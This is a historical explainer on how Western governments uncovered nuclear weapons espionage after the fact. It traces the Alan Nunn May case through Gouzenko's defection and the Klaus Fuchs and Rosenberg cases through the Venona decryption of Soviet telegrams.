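# How nuclear weapons espionage was detected after the fact

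## What it means to detect espionage after the fact

Nuclear weapons espionage is one state's secret collection of what another state knows about designing, making and using nuclear weapons. From the 1940s to the 1990s, spies took such information from the programmes of the United States and its allies, first for the Soviet Union and later for China as well. Most of the known thefts were discovered years after they happened, usually through evidence that did not come from the security measures protecting the secrets.

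Detection is delayed partly because a spy can steal information without removing it. Stolen plutonium should show up as missing at the next inventory, but when a thief copies a drawing, the original stays in its safe and the owner finds nothing missing. The U.S. law against stealing trade secrets for a foreign government therefore covers sketching, photographing and sending as well as carrying off. The U.S. Department of Justice's manual page on the law, *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element One*, explains that copied property never leaves its owner's control, though the copying may destroy the value of what the owner still has.

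Copying a secret leaves the original in place, so the owner has to learn of the loss from some other trace, which may take a long time to turn up. The detection lag is the time between the loss and its discovery. In nuclear cases, it has run from a few months to many years.

Guards do little to shorten the time between espionage and its detection. In 1999 President Clinton asked a panel of outside advisers, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999), to review security at the American nuclear weapons laboratories. The panel thought the laboratories' physical defences included some of the most advanced security technology in the world. But it found their vetting of staff, protection of information and watch for foreign spies weaker, and concluded that major leaks could have gone undetected "with relative ease".

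### Four steps

Detecting espionage after the fact takes four steps. The owner of the secrets has to learn that something was lost, establish what it was, find out who passed it on and from where, and judge what the other side gained. The third step is called attribution. A damage assessment is an official reconstruction of what was lost and what the other side gained.

A government can complete one of these steps and never complete the next. The United States learned in 1995 that China held secret information about the W88, the American warhead on the Trident II submarine missile, but, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, it never brought espionage charges against the scientist it suspected.

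*Damage Assessments*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets the procedure that all American intelligence agencies must follow for much of this work. Assessors must identify the compromised information, describe how it got out and for how long, look for foreign involvement and estimate the harm. A shorter exercise, the equity review, lists the information that may have been compromised and whose it was, without analysis. The directive covers secret intelligence, and other departments set their own rules for other secrets, but the same questions apply to weapon designs. The procedure starts once somebody knows of a disclosure or suspects one. It does not cover how anyone comes to suspect one, which in the nuclear cases often took years.

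A Department of Defense document describes a damage assessment review as "the final step in a lineal process", after reviews of the security breach and of how secret the material was. Nuclear cases have followed this order less neatly. In the 1990s, American analysts started from an apparent Chinese gain, a series of tests of small warheads, and reasoned backwards to a possible theft. *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information* (1999), a chapter by a House of Representatives committee under Christopher Cox, recounts this case.

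Attribution is difficult partly because many people need some portion of a weapon design, including those who calculate it, machine its parts, fit it to a missile and maintain it. By the end of the 1980s, more than 115,000 people were developing and producing nuclear weapons and their components at 14 American sites, according to a government estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024). Most of them never saw a complete design, but a stolen paper may contain only a few figures, and far more people will have seen those figures than the whole design.

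Officials may also be sure who a spy was but be unable to prosecute. American codebreakers identified some wartime Soviet sources, but the decrypted messages were the only good evidence against them, and officials would not reveal those messages in open court, according to *The VENONA Intercepts*, an Energy Department history published by its Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI). Intelligence officers can work with less evidence than a jury needs. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board noted that conclusions in this field often rest on probabilities. For most of the suspected losses at the weapons laboratories, it found that the record supported "plausible inferences" about the source and scope of the espionage but did not prove them.

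What the other side gained may be even harder to establish, because nobody can rerun a rival's weapons programme without the stolen papers to see how much longer it takes. In 1999 American officials tried to separate what China had learned by spying from what it had learned in other ways, including its own research. The Carnegie Endowment (1999) quoted their conclusion that the relative contribution of each "cannot be determined". The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board went further and allowed that the damage might be unknowable. It added that the state holding a stolen secret may not be the one whose spies stole it.

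### The laboratories and their secrets

Two American laboratories design nuclear warheads. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Lawrence Livermore, in California, began work in 1952 as its competitor. A third laboratory, Sandia, engineers the non-nuclear parts of the weapons. In the late 1990s each of the three employed between 6,000 and 8,000 people.

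The agency in charge of the US nuclear weapons programme has changed several times, which can confuse readers of the older cases. The army's Manhattan Engineer District, better known as the Manhattan Project, ran the wartime programme from 1942. According to the Congressional Research Service, responsibility lay with the civilian Atomic Energy Commission from 1946 to 1974, the Energy Research and Development Administration from 1974 to 1977, and the Energy Department from 1977. Congress created the Energy Department in response to the energy crisis of the 1970s, and the department inherited the weapons programme. In 1999 weapons and related work took up about $6 billion of its $18 billion budget. Since 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-autonomous agency inside the department, has managed the weapons work.

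Most of the secrets in these cases are Restricted Data, a separate legal class of information. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* explains that, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the class covers all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that fuels them, and the use of that material to produce energy. Information stays in the class until the government declassifies or removes it. Because the definition depends on subject matter, even an unmarked page can be Restricted Data, and the department has published a booklet, *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, to help officials recognise such material. According to the booklet, the rule is broad because lawmakers after 1945 saw nuclear weapons as so much more destructive than any others that slowing their spread called for extraordinary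 measures.

The terms "primary" and "secondary" recur in the official reports. The Arms Control Association describes a modern thermonuclear warhead, in general terms, as having two stages, a nuclear explosive called the primary and a second one, the secondary, which the primary's energy sets off.

### Spies, and the people who look for them

Counterintelligence is the work of finding out what foreign intelligence services are doing and thwarting it. Practitioners disagree about almost everything beyond that. Mark Reagan, a retired army colonel, included several pages of rival definitions in a glossary he edited for the American defence department, *Terms & Definitions of Interest for Counterintelligence Professionals* (2014). One of the more useful comes from William Odom, a former head of the National Security Agency, who distinguished counterintelligence from security. In his view, security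 consists of locks, clearances and rules, while counterintelligence supplies the knowledge of an adversary's officers and methods needed to make sensible rules. Once a secret has been stolen, security has already failed, and investigating the loss falls to counterintelligence.

Two agencies do most of the work of detecting past espionage in the United States. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) pursues spies inside the country and builds the criminal cases against them. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), founded in 1947, gathers intelligence abroad and cannot make arrests. A foreign official with information about a spy will often meet the CIA first, but the suspect he points to may be in New Mexico, where the FBI handles the case. The Energy Department also has counterintelligence staff.

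The Soviet Union also had two intelligence services. The KGB, the civilian service, handled both foreign espionage and security at home. It took that name only in 1954, but many writers use "KGB" loosely to include its wartime predecessors, among them the NKVD and NKGB. The GRU, the intelligence directorate of the Soviet general staff, ran its own networks, so a person who knew one service's spies might know nothing of the other's.

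A source, or agent, is someone who secretly supplies an intelligence service with information, and a handler is the officer who deals with that person. In its messages, the service refers to a source by a false name, called a cover name, so an outsider who reads them learns that a spy exists but not who it is. American investigators call such a person an unknown subject, and these cases are common enough that the defence department has kept a special team for them.

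A defector is an official of a foreign state who changes sides and brings information. A walk-in is anyone who offers information to an intelligence service unasked. The two can look alike at first. The receiving service has to consider whether its visitor is a "dangle", a person the other side has sent. A dangle may still carry real secrets, since false ones would not be convincing for long.

An intelligence service can gather secrets without stealing papers, by drawing information out of people in ordinary conversation, for example at a conference or over dinner during a laboratory visit. This is called elicitation, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board considered the Chinese services very good at it. The Cox committee's *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information* describes a "mosaic" method in which many people each collect a small piece and specialists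 in China put the pieces together. How much China obtained this way is disputed. Elicitation is hard to investigate because a scientist who let something slip may not know that he did.

### Six routes to discovery

The nuclear cases reached the attention of governments, and later of the public, by six main routes.

- A defector can describe his old service's sources, or bring out papers that mention them.
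- Codebreakers can read the other side's reports about its spies, as they did under Venona, the American programme, begun in 1943, that partly decrypted wartime Soviet intelligence telegrams.
- Archives can open decades later and give historians names that investigators never had or never published.
- Analysts can study a rival's nuclear tests and ask whether its weapons improved faster than its own research would explain.
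- A stranger can hand over a foreign document that has the owner's secrets in it.
- Computer logs can show that an employee copied or moved files, provided that somebody looks at them.

These routes provide different information. Someone who defects from an embassy may be able to name a spy but have only a vague idea of what the spy handed over. Telegrams can describe the material precisely but identify the source only by a cover name; according to OSTI, some of the people in the Venona messages remain unidentified. A nuclear test cannot identify anybody, and it is weak evidence of theft because the rival's scientists may have done the work themselves. Computer logs can link a named person to particular files at a particular minute, but they don't show whether a foreign government ever received them.

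Only the logs are the owner's own records. The other sources on the list depend on something the other side did or wrote, such as testing a bomb or sending a telegram, so the owner has little control over when they appear. The laboratories could have made better use of their logs. As late as 1999, the Cox committee was concerned that they had no procedures to prevent or detect the movement of secret files, including weapon designs, onto the unclassified parts of their computer systems.

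The known cases are only the ones that left a trace somebody eventually found, and a count of spies by year reflects when they were caught more than when they were active. American newspapers named 1985 the Year of the Spy because so many espionage cases broke that year. Larry Wu-Tai Chin, a former CIA analyst, was arrested that November on charges of having spied for China since 1952. According to Reagan's glossary, several other important spying operations began during 1985, but neither the press nor the CIA heard of them until years later.

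## Alan Nunn May: exposed by a Soviet defector in 1945

Alan Nunn May was a British physicist who worked on the Canadian side of the Manhattan Project. In 1945 he gave the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, a written report on atomic research and two samples of uranium. On 9 August the GRU's chief in Ottawa sent Moscow a telegram about one of the samples. The Canadian police had the telegram 29 days later, thanks to a Soviet defector, Igor Gouzenko. No other wartime atomic spy who was later convicted was discovered so quickly.

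### The clerk and his papers

Gouzenko came to Ottawa in June 1943 as cipher clerk to Colonel Nikolai Zabotin, the Soviet military attaché, who also ran a network of GRU sources in Canada. Two judges of Canada's Supreme Court, Taschereau and Kellock, later investigated the affair for their government. According to their *Report of the Royal Commission* (1946), Gouzenko saw nearly everything that passed between Zabotin and Moscow. He enciphered the colonel's telegrams and deciphered the replies, working in a room with steel shutters, beside the safe that held the files on individual sources. His job also included burning the papers that Zabotin no longer wanted.

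In August 1945 Moscow ordered Igor Gouzenko home with his wife and child. He decided to stay because he had come to like Canada, including its elections and full shops. During his last few weeks at the embassy he picked out papers that would prove the spying, left them in their files and turned over the corners so he could find them quickly. He walked out with them at about eight in the evening on 5 September.

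He first took them to a newspaper, which did not publish his story. He spent the next day going between government offices and the newspaper, and the Royal Commission found that nobody took him seriously that day. The prime minister, Mackenzie King, did hear about him, but at first wanted nothing to do with a man whose story would embarrass a wartime ally.

That evening Gouzenko noticed two men watching his building, and a neighbour took the family in for the night. Shortly before midnight four men from the embassy broke the lock on his empty flat and began to search it. The city police found one of them in a clothes closet. One of the four was Vitali Pavlov, who ran the separate Canadian network of the NKVD, the Soviet secret police. Another was a Lieutenant Angelov, who had received May's uranium from him. The next morning, 7 September, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police finally took Gouzenko's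 papers and put him under protection. The Soviet embassy accused him of stealing money and asked Canada to return him, but it did not answer when Canadian officials asked how much money he was supposed to have stolen.

The break-in had shown how badly the four Soviet officials wanted the papers back, so Gouzenko was unlikely to be a planted defector. The Royal Commission also made its own checks. A handwriting expert compared the papers with what Zabotin and two of his officers had written in a hunting lodge's guest book, and the handwriting matched. One Soviet note included a complaint that a source had turned up for a meeting on 25 August in a torrential downpour, and Ottawa's rain gauge had recorded the heaviest rain of the month that day.

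### What May had passed

May had moved from Cambridge to Canada in 1943, and he led a group at the Montreal Laboratory, where British and Canadian scientists were working on nuclear reactors. May said a man called at his Montreal flat in about February 1945. He would not name the man, but Gouzenko identified him as Angelov. They met several more times. May said he wanted to make sure the development of atomic energy "was not confined to U.S.A."

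Zabotin's telegram of 9 August contained May's information about the materials used in the New Mexico test and in the bomb dropped on Japan, including estimates of how much the American plants were producing. (The printed copy is dated July, which must be wrong because the message mentions the bombing.) Zabotin added that May had handed over 162 micrograms of uranium-233, a form of uranium made in reactors, on a piece of platinum. May later admitted giving Angelov a second sample, about a milligram of slightly enriched uranium-235, the form used in the Hiroshima bomb. One of Zabotin's officers flew to Moscow with the samples. May received at least $700 and two bottles of whisky, though he said he had taken the money against his will.

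Taking uranium, unlike copying a drawing, left something missing that a laboratory could notice, but the Royal Commission gave no sign that any had. It could not establish where May had got the uranium, though it thought Montreal possible. The Canadian army had also noticed nothing odd in its dealings with Zabotin, who asked it only for harmless things such as training pamphlets and lists of uniforms. When the commissioners asked the officer who handled these requests whether any had suggested that the Russians knew more than they should, he replied that he and his colleagues had been "absolute fools, had no idea at all".

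The damage from May's leak was harder to judge than whether he had leaked. According to the Royal Commission, nobody in Canada knew how to make an atomic bomb, so May could not have revealed that, but his information would still have helped Soviet research considerably. He also knew a good deal about the experimental plant at Chalk River, Ontario, which a witness called unique, but the commissioners could not establish how much of this he had told Angelov. May maintained that most of his report had since been published or was about to be, and the American government had indeed published an official account of the bomb project, the Smyth Report, that August.

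In one of Gouzenko's telegrams, dated 22 August, the GRU's director told Zabotin to arrange to get documents on the bomb, including drawings and calculations. This suggests that May had not already supplied them.

### From a cover name to a conviction

May's cover name, Alek, did not reveal who he was. But his job in Canada was ending, and Zabotin and the director spent part of the summer arranging for him to meet a new handler in London. In telegrams printed by the Royal Commission, they wrote that Alek had to fly to London at the beginning of September and would work at King's College in the Strand, where the handler could find him through the telephone book. Few people can have fit that description. Gouzenko had also read files and overheard conversations at the embassy, and could match some of the cover names to real names himself.

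The telegrams gave instructions for the meeting. May was to walk along Great Russell Street, opposite the British Museum, with *The Times* under his left arm, and a man carrying *Picture Post* would ask him the shortest way to the Strand. The first date was 7 October, but May did not go. He later explained that secret meetings no longer seemed appropriate once governments were releasing information and might agree to control atomic energy internationally.

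Nunn May confessed in writing in February 1946. The Royal Commission dates his arrest to the same month, but later accounts date it to March. He pleaded guilty, and on 1 May a London judge sentenced him to ten years' penal servitude, of which he served about six and a half.

The British and Canadians had strong evidence against May in September 1945 but did not arrest him for another five or six months. Politics caused at least part of the delay. historyofrights.ca, a website on the history of civil liberties in Canada, lists British intelligence files in which officials worried about Canadian Prime Minister Mackenzie King's delays and discussed how to help the Canadian police press him to act. The British, Canadian and American governments also drew up an agreement on how to proceed.

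Once the authorities did act, they could use Gouzenko's telegrams in court with less risk than the decrypted ones that American officials later withheld. The Soviet embassy had already searched its missing cipher clerk's flat, so the Canadians revealed little by publishing what he had brought.

The Soviets' knowledge of the defection also hampered the investigation. Their officers had a month to call off the London meeting, whatever May's own reasons for staying away. Zabotin left Ottawa in December without telling the Canadians and sailed on a Soviet ship that slipped out of New York at night. Information also leaked from the British side through Kim Philby, an officer of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, who was secretly working for Moscow. Coldspur's *On Philby, Gouzenko, and ELLI*, an essay on a blog about intelligence history, examines how MI6, and Philby with it, took control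 of the case from the domestic service, MI5.

### How short the lag really was

The 29-day lag is counted from Zabotin's report of the uranium to the morning the police received his telegram. The lag from Angelov's first visit was about seven months. May had also passed the contents of an American report to the Soviets while he was still at Cambridge, before anyone in Ottawa had a file on him. The Royal Commission's account of his case covers only what he did in Canada.

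Seven months was quick compared with other cases. A chronology of Venona by the NSA, the American codebreaking agency, dates the exposure of Klaus Fuchs and Julius Rosenberg to between 1948 and 1951, several years after they had passed their wartime secrets. Codebreakers would probably have taken even longer to find May, because their early successes were against the KGB's traffic and the same chronology dates their work on GRU messages only to 1952 and 1953. If Gouzenko had gone home as ordered, May might have continued lecturing in London for years, perhaps with a new handler.

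The papers Gouzenko brought made the difference because they were current. He took them from a working safe while the people in them were still active and before anyone told him to burn them. He also seems to have known things he had no papers for, and those leads were less successful. During a year at GRU headquarters in Moscow, he had seen telegrams about networks in many other countries, and after defecting he gave hints about a source with the cover name ELLI. Coldspur looks only at the first four months, September to December 1945, when the hints were freshest, and still finds many questions unanswered.

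### What Gouzenko could not see

The Soviet embassy had five cipher clerks. According to Taschereau and Kellock, they served the ambassador's staff, the commercial office, the Communist Party's representative, the NKVD and the military attaché, and each used a cipher that the others did not know. Gouzenko could read only the military attaché's cipher, so he could describe the attaché's network in great detail but say little about the others, even though their clerks worked in the same locked wing.

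Gouzenko knew that the NKVD had its own network, and believed it was older and larger than Zabotin's. He had learned about it mostly from disputes between the two services, which sometimes went after the same person. When Zabotin's office asked Pavlov about a man called Norman, Pavlov told them not to touch him because his own people were working with him. Zabotin reported this to Moscow in telegrams that Gouzenko handled. Taschereau and Kellock concluded that the NKVD network certainly existed, but they could not identify its agents or establish how far it reached. Gouzenko warned them that only a small part of what existed had come out.

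The most damaging wartime atomic sources, Fuchs among them, reported from Los Alamos to the civilian service that became the KGB, so their material did not pass through Zabotin's office. Even an honest clerk with a perfect memory could have worked in Ottawa for the whole war without learning that they existed. The evidence available after May's conviction therefore could not establish that he was the only atomic source. The Royal Commission found no suggestion that anyone else had disclosed atomic information, but it limited that finding to the evidence before it, which was mostly about one service in one country.

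### Elizabeth Bentley and a man called Julius

A second informant in 1945, Elizabeth Bentley, came from the civilian side. She was an American who had carried messages and handled sources for the KGB's predecessors, at first under the Soviet agent Jacob Golos. She went to the FBI that November. Because she was an American and not a foreign official, she was not strictly a defector, but what she could expose also depended on the work she had done. The Nuclear Museum records that on 30 November she signed a 108-page confession identifying a number of the sources that she and Golos had provided.

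Bentley knew little about atomic espionage. When Julius and Ethel Rosenberg stood trial in 1951, she testified that a man who called himself Julius used to telephone her, and that Golos would then go to meet him. *Bentley, Elizabeth, 1908-1963*, a biography in the SNAC archival database, treats this as only a vague link between Golos and Rosenberg. A trial extract published by Famous Trials adds that she knew roughly where the caller lived, in Knickerbocker Village, a large housing complex in Manhattan. The judge left the jury to decide whether the caller was Julius Rosenberg.

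The first name and housing complex that Bentley gave did not lead the FBI to Rosenberg, though in hindsight they look like enough to check against a list of tenants. Bentley had named many other people whom she knew far better, and Golos, who could have said who Julius was, had died in 1943. The Venona telegrams and the arrests that followed Fuchs's exposed Rosenberg several years later.

### Whose timetable

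The governments whose secrets were stolen had no control over when either informant came forward. Bentley was angry with her Soviet superiors for taking away her sources, and according to the Nuclear Museum she was also drinking heavily and increasingly paranoid. Gouzenko had been ordered home. The Canadians could decide only how to receive him, and they handled it badly for a day and a half.

Moscow first recalled Gouzenko in September 1944, and he stayed only because Zabotin objected. If Zabotin had let him go then, Gouzenko would have returned to Moscow or gone to the police some months before Angelov first called on May.

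## Klaus Fuchs: identified from decrypted Soviet telegrams

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist who fled to Britain in the 1930s, joined the British atomic project and went to America with a British team in 1943. At Los Alamos he worked on the plutonium bomb and passed detailed notes on its design to the Soviet Union. By 1949 he was head of the theoretical division at Harwell, Britain's atomic research establishment. American codebreakers identified him from Soviet telegrams that were about five years old. Neither Gouzenko nor Bentley had named him as a spy.

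### How the Soviet cipher worked

Soviet intelligence officers in the United States sent stolen papers home by courier and used telegrams for urgent business and short reports. They gave the telegrams to American cable companies, so the US Army could easily get copies, but a Soviet clerk had already encrypted the text twice. Cecil Phillips, one of the codebreakers, explains the procedure in Benson and Warner's *Venona* (1996), a collection of documents published by the CIA and the NSA.

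The clerk first replaced the words of his message with four-digit numbers, called code groups, from a codebook that listed one for each common word or phrase. He then added the digits on the next page of a one-time pad, a booklet of random digits, to his code groups, one digit at a time. When a sum came to ten or more, he kept only the last digit, so 9 plus 3 gave 2. Moscow had a copy of the same page and subtracted its digits to recover the code groups.

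Suppose that 0950 stands for "battleship" and 4127 for "factory", and that two clerks have the same pad page and have both reached the digits 7382.

| | First telegram | Second telegram |
|---|---|---|
| Code group | 0950 | 4127 |
| Digits from the pad | 7382 | 7382 |
| Number sent | 7232 | 1409 |

A codebreaker who has only the first telegram can learn nothing from 7232, even with a stolen codebook. Each of the ten thousand possible code groups would produce 7232 with some choice of pad digits, and all choices are equally likely.

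With both telegrams, the codebreaker can subtract 1409 from 7232 digit by digit, again without carrying, and get 6833. Subtracting the original code groups, 4127 from 0950, in the same way also gives 6833, because the pad's digits cancel out. If *p* and *q* are the two code groups and *k* is the pad's number, then (*p* + *k*) − (*q* + *k*) = *p* − *q*, with each digit worked out separately and tens ignored.

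The codebreaker can use the difference to test guesses, though it does not reveal either word. If he suspects that the second telegram has "factory" at this point, he adds 4127 to 6833 and gets 0950 for the first. If 0950 often turns up elsewhere, the guess may be right. One pair of numbers is weak evidence, so the analysts worked through whole pages, and a proposed reading had to make sense in both telegrams.

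### The duplicated pages of 1942

For a few months in early 1942, the KGB's cryptographic centre printed more than 35,000 pad pages in duplicate. Its staff bound the copies into different pads, often with different page numbers, so the clerks who used them could not tell that the pages were duplicates. One copy might go to the Soviet trade mission, which sent telegrams about American supplies throughout the war, and the other to the KGB's office in New York. A codebreaker could then use a routine message about freight to help read a message about spies that was encrypted with the same page.

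Phillips did not know why the centre had done this. In *Venona*, the NSA's historian, Hatch (2022), suggests wartime pressure as the German armies approached Moscow. Light Blue Touchpaper (2018), a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, supposes that the Russians thought using a pad twice was safe enough. Codebreakers elsewhere might have agreed. The blog quotes the British codebreaker John Tiltman, who recalled that his side could read hardly anything except one or two very formulaic messages. Because the centre took care to separate the copies, the duplication looks more like a deliberate shortcut than a printer's accident.

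Soviet clerks used up most of the duplicates between 1942 and 1944, but duplicates still appeared on the line between Moscow and Canberra in 1948.

### From a rumour of peace to a list of physicists

The Army began studying these telegrams to check rumours that Germany and the Soviet Union were secretly discussing peace, not to find spies. Haynes and Klehr (2017), in *Venona*, trace the programme to Colonel Carter Clarke of military intelligence, whose officers heard the rumours in 1943.

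Gene Grabeel, who had been a schoolteacher a few weeks earlier, and Lieutenant Leonard Zubko began work on 1 February 1943 at Arlington Hall, the Army's codebreaking headquarters in Virginia. According to Benson (1995), an internal history of Venona, they had two tables in one corner of a room. The British liaison officer had a desk in another corner, although the Army was not telling the British about the project.

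Grabeel and Zubko already had several filing cabinets of material, because the Army had been collecting Soviet telegrams since 1939 without trying to read them. Army radio stations had intercepted some. Others came from the cable company RCA, where an officer supposedly on a course of study photographed foreign telegrams in a room the company had set aside for him.

The analysts sorted the telegrams by route and cipher type and found five Soviet users, though they took years to identify them all. In the autumn of 1943 Lieutenant Richard Hallock, an archaeologist in peacetime, found signs of duplicated pad pages in the trade telegrams.

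On 1 May 1944 the KGB made the work easier by changing how its clerks showed which pad page they had used. The new method left the page number undisguised. Benson and Warner think that nervous officials may have wanted a change after Lauchlin Currie, a White House aide, apparently told Soviet contacts that the Americans were about to break a Soviet code. Phillips worked out the new method that November. He and his colleagues could then match hundreds of pages in a second system with pages in the trade telegrams, though they did not yet know that the second system was the KGB's.

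They also had no codebook. Meredith Gardner, a language teacher who had worked on German and Japanese messages during the war, began reconstructing it in 1946. NSA's *The Venona Breakthrough*, two declassified chapters of Benson's history, describes his progress in detail. When he started, his colleagues had removed the pad digits from about 2,000 code groups but knew the meanings of only about 20. On 31 July he made out an English phrase spelled in Russian letters, "Defense will not win wars". The Army then moved him to Bulgarian messages for three months. In the two weeks after his return, he proposed meanings for 86 more groups, and 82 of them were right.

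In December 1946 Gardner broke the table that Soviet clerks used to spell out English words, which let him read names. On 20 December he read part of a telegram, sent from New York two years earlier, that listed scientists working on the atomic bomb. The list had seventeen names, including Niels Bohr, Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller, and several were garbled. Fuchs was not on it, but the telegram made it hard to keep believing that the messages were ordinary diplomatic traffic.

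Gardner and his colleagues eventually worked out more than 8,400 of the codebook's 10,000 groups without seeing a copy. American soldiers found a partly burned Soviet codebook in Germany in 1945, but it belonged to an older system, and nobody connected it with Venona until 1953. Several popular accounts nevertheless credit a captured codebook for the work. Coldspur's blog essay *Inkblots and Bullet Holes* argues that published histories of the programme, including official ones, contradict each other on many such points.

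### Bringing in the FBI

In the summer of 1947 Gardner wrote a report on the cover names he had found. The Army had no authority to investigate American civilians, so Clarke quietly approached the FBI's liaison officer, Wesley Reynolds, and asked for every Soviet cover name the bureau knew. Reynolds expected to find a handful and came back with about 200. Hardly any matched Gardner's, but the Army and the FBI were now working together.

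Reynolds brought Robert Lamphere, an FBI counterintelligence supervisor, to Arlington Hall for a formal meeting on 19 October 1948, and Lamphere and Gardner met alone the next day. For the next several years, Lamphere took the translations to the FBI's investigators and brought back what they found. The FBI also helped with the codebreaking itself by supplying copies of Russian commercial messages from 1944, which Gardner had requested. Lamphere recalled that when they next met, about two weeks later, Gardner was "the most excited that I ever saw him", as quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*.

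Officials would not reveal the telegrams in court, so the FBI could use the translations only as leads, which Hatch calls "starter kits". Agents had to find separate proof of anything they learned from Gardner, preferably a confession.

### What the codebreakers could read

Their success varied enormously with the date and place of a telegram. The NSA's published history gives these figures for KGB telegrams to Moscow:

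| Sent from | Year | Share readable |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 1942 | 1.8% |
| New York | 1943 | 15% |
| New York | 1944 | 49% |
| Washington | 1945 | 1.5% |

The share of telegrams the analysts could break varied from year to year, mostly because the number of duplicated pad pages varied. The New York office sent nearly 1,300 telegrams in 1942, and the analysts broke 23 of them. In 1943 it sent about as many, and they broke more than 200, although these messages used an older codebook that delayed the work until the 1950s. They never read the New York telegrams of 1939 to 1941. Even a "readable" telegram might have long gaps, some permanent because the clerk had used a page with no duplicate.

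Hatch puts the number translated at about 2,000 of some 8,000 KGB messages and about 500 of some 7,000 from Soviet military intelligence. Phillips very roughly estimated that each translation might have taken one person a year.

A spy's chance of discovery therefore depended on which office reported on him, and when. Fuchs spent the first half of 1944 in New York, and that year's New York telegrams were the most readable of all. He had been passing secrets in Britain since 1941, but Venona's codebreakers had few telegrams from Britain to work on. In 1946 Phillips visited the British codebreakers and learned from Tiltman that they had hardly any Soviet diplomatic telegrams from the war. Tiltman had ordered the collection destroyed because nobody could read it.

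### How a cover name became a man

Occasionally a decrypted KGB telegram included a person's real name. When the KGB's New York office wanted to recruit a Soviet ship-loading inspector called Mamlyga, it sent Moscow his full name and added that he would be known as EM from then on. It named the physicist Theodore Hall in much the same way. A cover name could also hint at the person's identity. The KGB called the film producer Boris Morros FROST, and the Russian word for frost, *moroz*, resembles his surname.

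Guessing identities from hints was risky. In August 1947 Colonel Lester Forney of Army intelligence suggested identities for six of Gardner's cover names, and all six were wrong. He also thought that "Sergey" might be Gregory Silvermaster, a government economist whom Bentley had accused. Silvermaster's cover name was actually ROBERT, the next name in Forney's note. Some people with cover names were not spies, including President Roosevelt, whom the KGB called KAPITAN.

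The FBI did better by comparing details in the telegrams with official records. A January 1945 telegram mentioned that a source called SIMA had a new post at the Justice Department in Washington. Lamphere found that Judith Coplon, an analyst there, had transferred from New York at the right time. Agents sent documents through her office as bait. In March 1949 they arrested her while she was with a Soviet official and had papers in her handbag. She was the first person arrested on a lead from Venona. Courts later overturned both of her convictions.

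Since 1947, Gardner had been finding references to a source on the atomic project whom the KGB called REST and later CHARLES. The best clue to his identity was a scientific paper that the KGB's New York office had quoted in a telegram about REST. Investigators could look up the paper and see that Fuchs had written it.

That was strong evidence but not conclusive, since a spy could pass on a colleague's paper. British investigators also considered Rudolf Peierls, another German-born physicist, who had brought Fuchs into atomic research and had come to New York with the same British team. But the telegrams included details about CHARLES's life and movements. In November 1944 the New York office told Moscow that, although it had expected CHARLES to return to England, it had learned through his sister that he had not gone. Fuchs had a sister in Massachusetts, and he had moved to Los Alamos that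 August. According to Coldspur, such details confirmed the identification.

The NSA dates Fuchs's identification to the summer of 1949, while Benson and Warner date it to September. A memorandum about Fuchs from Lamphere to Gardner is dated 26 September. By then Fuchs had been spying on and off for eight years, and analysts had been reading fragments about him for up to two years.

The British could not show Fuchs or a jury the telegrams, so they needed a confession. They began questioning him in late 1949, and he confessed in January 1950. On 1 March a London judge sentenced him to fourteen years in prison, the maximum.

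### Gold, Greenglass and the Rosenbergs

In America, Fuchs had given his material to a courier he knew only as Raymond. The FBI had seen the same man referred to as GOOSE in the telegrams, but neither name was much help in identifying him. Fuchs said that Raymond had some training in chemistry. Lamphere recalled that New York had at least fifty thousand chemists, and that the physical description seemed to fit about two million American men.

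In May 1950, after long negotiations with the British government, Lamphere went to London to question Fuchs. On 22 May he showed Fuchs photographs of Harry Gold, a chemist the FBI suspected, and Fuchs recognised him as Raymond. The FBI arrested Gold in Philadelphia the same day.

Gold confessed too, and his account and further work on the telegrams pointed to David Greenglass, a machinist who had worked at Los Alamos during the war. Lamphere had been looking for such a person since February, when he decided that a source called CALIBRE must have been an enlisted man posted there. Greenglass confessed on 15 June and implicated his sister Ethel's husband, Julius Rosenberg, a New York engineer. Agents questioned Rosenberg the next day, followed him for a month and then arrested him.

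Gardner had been reading about Rosenberg for three years. In 1947, Gardner's first report on cover names included a man called LIBERAL, previously ANTENNA, who had a 29-year-old wife named Ethel and had been married for about five years. In April 1948 Gardner wrote that so much was known about LIBERAL, his wife and his friends that it ought to be possible to identify him.

Analysts at first misread a partly decrypted telegram as describing ANTENNA as a 25-year-old who had taken a course at Cooper Union, a college in New York, and worked in an Army laboratory. When they recovered more of the text, they realised that ANTENNA had been describing somebody else, an engineer called Al Sarant. The NSA's history suggests that this mistake sent the FBI in the wrong direction for a time.

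Army intelligence may have identified LIBERAL as Julius Rosenberg long before the FBI did. Gardner and his superior, Oliver Kirby, both remembered a 1948 note that named Rosenberg as the probable LIBERAL, citing an Army source. Lamphere did not believe this account. Benson did, but he could not find the note and did not know what had happened to the information afterwards. FBI papers still listed LIBERAL as unidentified on 23 June 1950, a week after agents had first questioned Rosenberg.

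Greenglass's confession gave the FBI Julius Rosenberg's name, and the telegrams confirmed it a few days later. The telegrams are much weaker evidence against his wife, Ethel. In the one that named her, the New York office wrote that she knew about her husband's work but that she "does not work". Gardner suggested that the KGB meant secret work, which would mean that she knew what Julius was doing but was not an active source herself. Hatch nevertheless writes that the government knew both of them were guilty.

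Julius and Ethel Rosenberg were convicted in 1951 and executed in 1953. Harry Gold and David Greenglass went to prison. FBI agent Robert Lamphere had little sympathy for either of the Rosenbergs, but he opposed Ethel's execution.

### The dispute over ALES

Some of the FBI's other identifications are still disputed. The best known is that of Alger Hiss, a State Department official who had nothing to do with the bomb. Whittaker Chambers, a former courier for Soviet military intelligence, publicly accused him in 1948, and a jury convicted him of perjury in January 1950. That year the FBI also decided that he was the source called ALES in a KGB telegram of 30 March 1945.

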